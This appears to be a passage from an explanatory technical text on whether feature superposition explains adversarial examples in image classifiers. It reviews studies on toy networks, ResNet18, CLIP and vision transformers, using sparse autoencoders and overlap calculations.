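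Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic units, such as the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts. But a polysemantic unit doesn't prove that a layer is in superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that perpendicular features also produce such units if their directions don't line up with single units. They therefore define a layer as being in superposition when its features' directions overlap and each feature can still be read back.

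### How slight changes switch on an unrelated feature

To read a feature, the next layer takes a weighted sum along its direction. If feature *i* has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature *j* is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features *i*

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is the interference from the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature *j*.

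Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. One of them is feathers, and its overlap with each of the other 99 is either 0.2 or −0.2. The next layer subtracts 0.5 from the reading for feathers and replaces negative results with zero. In a photograph of a bus, there are no feathers, and the features that are present add 0.2 through interference. Five changes have these effects:

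| Change to the features | Reading for feathers | Passed to the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 |
| One other feature changes by 0.05 | up to 0.21 | 0 |
| All 99 change by 0.05, up or down at random | typically 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 |
| All 99 change by 0.05, each in the direction that raises the reading | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| Only feathers changes, by 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Each of the 99 small changes adds only 0.01 to the reading, but together they make the network treat the bus as having feathers. The changes in the last two rows have the same total length, about 0.5, but the indirect route is more effective. The small effects add up as they do in the panda example, with overlaps in place of weights.

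The effect also depends on how crowded the features are. The example has 100 features in 20 dimensions, or 5 per dimension. If the directions are spread evenly, the squared overlaps of one feature with all 100, including 1 for itself, also add up to 5. The most effective perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with feathers. It moves the feathers reading √5, or about 2.2, times as far as a change of the same length to feathers alone, and four fifths of its squared length comes from changes to the other 99 features.

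On this account, a difference image looks meaningless because most of it has nothing to do with the new label. To make the network detect feathers in a picture of a bus and label it an ostrich, the perturbation might slightly strengthen the features for brickwork and fur and weaken those for water and wheels, because their directions overlap with the direction for feathers. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tend to use opposite directions for features that rarely occur together, so the features that interfere most may well have little in common.

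*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that an attack can use interference at every layer. The perturbation could then raise the fur feature slightly without drawing fur, by changing many features in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. This would make the perturbation much harder to read and could explain why magnifying it doesn't reveal faint bricks or fur, but nobody has traced the process through a network that classifies photographs.

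Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by attacking their toy networks with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They note that the weakness could persist even with unlimited training data, because superposition would still be the best way to store rare features. This explanation differs from the view that overfitting to a limited set of pictures causes the problem. But they were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

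### Toy networks with 100 features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the connection in both directions. The researchers trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often the features were present, from always to 10% of the time. The rarer the features, the more of them a network stored, and the more its output changed under attack. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs, which the researchers couldn't explain.

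Making the features rarer also changes the test inputs, so the networks weren't all tested with the same attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the crowded networks look less vulnerable, because fewer of their units would be above the cut-off and able to respond.

Their second experiment avoids part of this problem. They trained new networks on equal parts ordinary and attacked inputs, without changing how rare the original features were. These networks became less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair the researchers examined closely, features interfered with each other about half as much on average in the robust network as in the ordinary one. Elhage and colleagues had earlier tried something similar, and could remove superposition completely only by training against perturbations 80% as long as the input.

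The robust networks were often less vulnerable than ordinary ones with the same number of features per dimension, so vulnerability can't depend only on how many features a network stores. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of directions are easier to attack than others.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In a toy network, the researchers decide what the features are. In a trained image network nobody knows them in advance, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. QuocNet was a sparse autoencoder for pictures, but here the input is the list *h* of another network's activations in one layer. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list *z* of feature values and then tries to rebuild *h*:

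z = max(0, Vh + c)

h′ = Dz

V and D are tables of weights, *c* is a list of biases, and each column of *D* is the direction of one estimated feature. Training minimizes

‖h − h′‖² + λ · (sum of the values in z)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, so most of them stay at zero for any one image. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 0.7 and 0.7. The autoencoder could describe them with one feature per unit, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or with a single feature halfway between the two, for a penalty of 0.99λ. Both descriptions are equally accurate, so training favors the single feature. Another version, called TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values.

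In the second step of the method, people look at the images that activate each feature and name the feature. These names need the same testing as names for units.

### Active features in ResNet18

If attacks work through interference, they should activate many extra features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, and counted how many features were active for ordinary images and for images attacked with the fast gradient sign method (one step) or projected gradient descent (repeated steps). Each figure is an average over 100,000 images:

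| Part of the network | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The repeated attack nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, as the proposal predicts, but the one-step attack hardly changed it. Gorton and Lewis think that repeated steps are better at exploiting interference that builds up from layer to layer. Elsewhere, though, a single step was enough to change a classifier's label for an image from panda to gibbon. If the one-step attack also changed many labels here, a large rise in active features isn't necessary for an error. We can't tell from the counts whether it did, because they are given without the success rate of either attack.

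These results also lack a comparison with random noise, so some of the rise could be a general response to unusual images. Some may also occur because the repeated steps can continue after the label has changed, driving the wrong score far higher than necessary. Recording the count at the step where the label first changes would test this.

The description of the network also appears to contain an error. Gorton and Lewis give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the usual widths for a ResNet-50, whereas a standard ResNet18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. Their autoencoders had eight features for every dimension, so the one for the last stage had either 4,096 or 16,384 features. The 126 features active for an ordinary image are then about 3% or 0.8% of the total. The comparison between ordinary and attacked images doesn't depend on which widths are right.

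In a separate test, Gorton and Lewis compared four versions of ResNet18, one trained normally and three trained to resist increasingly large perturbations. With the same number of features per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But a robust network's activations may vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the directions overlap. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference even between ordinary networks. A ResNet's activations were trivially easy to reconstruct compared with those of DINOv2 and CLIP, apparently because its features were so specific to ImageNet.

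Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that both measurements are stand-ins for superposition. They had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its vulnerability changed, so they couldn't estimate how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

### Robust networks with more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" instead of active ones. If pᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total activity over many images, the count is

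F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing *F* by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training increased the number of features when the task was easy and the network was large, but reduced it when the task was harder or the network was small. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones. Classifying images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes is a much harder task, so the two studies may be compatible. But the result contradicts the simple prediction that a network becomes robust by storing fewer features.

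One weakness of the measure is that *F* rises when a network uses the same features more evenly, even if the network has learned nothing new. Bereska and colleagues recommend using *F* only to compare networks, and say that the causal connection between superposition and robustness has not yet been established.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

A stronger test is to predict the perturbation itself. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) does this for a toy classifier. An earlier version of the study supplied the two-dimensional classifier in the section on curve detectors. Each number in the input is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it answers, so the classes'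 directions overlap.

In this task, unlike with photographs, the researchers can find the exact correct answer after any perturbation by adding up the evidence again. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

Let wₛ be the direction of the original class and wₜ that of the class an attack aims for. The perturbation that raises the second score most, relative to the first, changes each input *i* in proportion to

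vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input. Suppose the first class has the direction (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), so that wₜ − wₛ is (−1, 1). The effect on a third class depends on where its direction lies:

| Direction of the third class | Change to its evidence | Changes to the first and second classes |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | −1 and +1 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | −1.41 | −1 and +1 |

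In the second row, the evidence changes most for a class that is neither the original answer nor the new one. This perturbation would be hard to explain without knowing the directions. Both rows have three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine what an attack looks like.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with perturbations found by projected gradient descent. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was 0 for random directions.

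These figures are less impressive than they look because the toy network computes only weighted sums, which makes the formula the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Projected gradient descent follows nearly the same gradient, so it would agree with the formula in such a network even if no directions overlapped, although the perturbation would then change the evidence for only two classes.

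The better evidence comes from removing the overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any perturbation large enough to change the network's answer also changed the correct one. With more classes per dimension, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
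| Accuracy under attack with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy under attack with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

For a given number of classes per dimension, the wider network was usually more robust, so crowding isn't the only influence even here. But the experiment changes the amount of superposition and shows that vulnerability changes with it, which Gorton and Lewis couldn't do in ResNet18.

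### Why a perturbation works on a second network

The formula depends only on how the directions lie relative to one another. Rotating them all together doesn't change any overlap, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best perturbation, even if their individual units have nothing in common.

To control the arrangement, Stevinson and colleagues varied which kinds of evidence tended to occur together in the training data. They then trained networks from different random starting weights and tried each network's perturbations on the others. The similarity figures below are for 6 classes in 2 dimensions:

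| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of the networks' arrangements | Perturbations that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Each class varies independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes vary in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes form a ring, and neighbors occur together | 0.92 | 98% |

Nearly all attacks transferred between networks when the data determined how their features were arranged, but almost none did when the data left each network to learn its own arrangement. This could partly explain why perturbations transferred between Szegedy's digit networks, which learned from different examples of the same ten digits. It would also explain why some perturbations work on only one network.

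The explanation may not hold for the most accurate classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 to nearly 100% accuracy. The classes ended up evenly spaced, in an order that changed between runs. If perturbations transfer between networks like these, either the shared overlaps must be in earlier layers or something else must cause the transfer.

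### A vision transformer with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on photographs, passing the activations through a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the bottleneck had 2 to 10 dimensions. They could no longer calculate the best perturbation from the overlaps alone, because 12 layers of nonlinear arithmetic lie between the pixels and the bottleneck, but they could still test whether the overlaps predict an attack's side effects.

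In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". For every successful attack, the researchers compared these side effects, estimated from the gradient at the pixels, with the effects that the overlaps in the last layer predict. They left out the original and new classes, which would have matched automatically. All the attacks changed pixel values by at most 2 levels:

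| Dimensions in the bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured side effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

A ResNet-50 showed the same trend, with correlations falling from 0.80 to 0.33. Its ordinary accuracy was above 94% at every width, so the trend isn't limited to poor classifiers.

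In the last row of the table, widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap between classes, but the network remained almost as easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that low capacity isn't the only cause of vulnerability. The result also shows that overlap between classes in the last layer isn't what makes the wider network vulnerable. Overlap shapes the attack when it is present, but attacks on the wider network succeed in some other way. They could exploit interference in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't measure, or something unrelated to superposition.

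Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition "suffices" for adversarial vulnerability but isn't necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change, so superposition may explain most of the vulnerability in a network with too few dimensions for its features, and little of it in another network.

AlexNet's last hidden layer has 4,096 units, enough for 1,000 perpendicular directions, so its width gives no particular reason to expect overlapping classes. ResNet18's last hidden layer has only 512 units, too few for 1,000 perpendicular directions. But width only sets an upper limit on the number of dimensions a layer uses, so a wide layer can behave like a narrow one. In transformers without a bottleneck, the researchers increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the 384-dimensional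 activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and measured side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. AlexNet may also store many more features than it has classes, which would put its earlier layers in superposition whether or not classes overlap in the last one.

### Comparing two near-identical photographs

With a sparse autoencoder, an experimenter can run an image of a bus and its altered copy through the network and list the features whose values changed, which a difference image can't show. If the features have reliable names, the list shows what the network lost and gained, as the units for snow and beds did when an altered image's classification changed from ski resort to bedroom.

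The first requirement is that the autoencoder, which learned from ordinary images, also captures the effects of a perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues checked this in CLIP, using autoencoders that describe 768 activations with 49,152 features. They took 10,000 photographs that CLIP labeled correctly and perturbed copies that it mislabeled. They then replaced the activations of one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the later layers compute as usual:

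| Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct after replacement | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Perturbed photographs, correct after replacement | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Photographs with random noise, correct after replacement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

In the first three of these layers, the reconstruction preserved almost all the correct labels and almost all the errors, so the cause of the wrong label must be in the list of feature values. In layer 11, the reconstruction lost more of both. The researchers also plotted how many features each kind of image activated and how much the lists overlapped, but they describe these results as preliminary and draw no firm conclusions from them.

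The list of features that change is likely to be long. In ResNet18's last stage, the repeated attack raised the average number of active features by 225, so at least that many switched on per image on average, and others may have switched off or changed in strength. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports that changes are also spread across many features in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Its method ranks features by how much more active they are for perturbed images than for clean ones, then flags any image that activates too many of the top features. This worked well even on types of images not used for the ranking, but it needed at least 128 features to detect attacks reliably.

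Detecting an attack this way doesn't explain it, because the method works without identifying what the 128 features mean or which of them caused the wrong answer. To find the causes, an experimenter would have to restore features to their original values, singly and in groups, and see when the original label returns, as Rathi and Yu did with InceptionV1's units. Restoring one sparse autoencoder feature might have more effect than restoring one unit, if the feature captures a change spread over many units, but the studies of CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL don't include that test.

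### How far to trust the feature list

InceptionV1 is an encouraging case because researchers already knew a lot about its early layers. Its ten curve units cover most angles, with some gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on those layers and found additional curve detectors that fill the gaps. No single unit had revealed them. Researchers had reason to expect these detectors, so the result is more convincing than a new feature that merely looks coherent.

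In later layers, it is harder to say what the right features would be. Olson and colleagues compared DINOv2's features with WordNet, a catalog that groups words into categories such as "whale" and "woodwind instrument". For each feature, they found the smallest category containing all the ImageNet classes that activated it, then calculated the share of that category's classes that activated the feature. Across all 40 layers, this share was more than 99% for 479 of 491,520 sparse autoencoder features, only 6 of the same number of random directions, and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original activations.

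The features are clearly better than random directions on this test. But 479 is about one in a thousand, so most entries on a list of changed features wouldn't correspond to a complete named category. Some of the others may be good features for stripes or corners, which a comparison with WordNet categories would miss. Olson and colleagues also found that the autoencoder can lose useful information. A simple classifier labeled ImageNet photographs with 80.1% accuracy from a ResNet's activations and 78.3% from the autoencoder's features.

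Shi and colleagues describe three further problems. A sparse autoencoder can split one of the network's features into several, which would make a single change look like many. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The network also may not use a feature that people can describe well. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread across layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer could miss or see only in part.

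Even a perfect list of features would not explain how the network computes them from pixels. The list might show that the altered bus image activates the fur and brickwork features slightly more, and that these overlap with the feather feature. But to explain why slightly increasing one pixel's red value strengthens the fur feature, an experimenter would have to trace the change through all the earlier layers, where it is again spread over many overlapping features.

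Superposition complicates that tracing because it also affects the weights. Some connections between features exist only because the features' directions overlap, and don't reflect anything useful the network has learned. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining one example to explaining the whole network. For ordinary photographs, leaving these weights out might make a circuit readable. But an adversarial perturbation may work largely through them, and the readable circuit would then be missing the part that caused the error.
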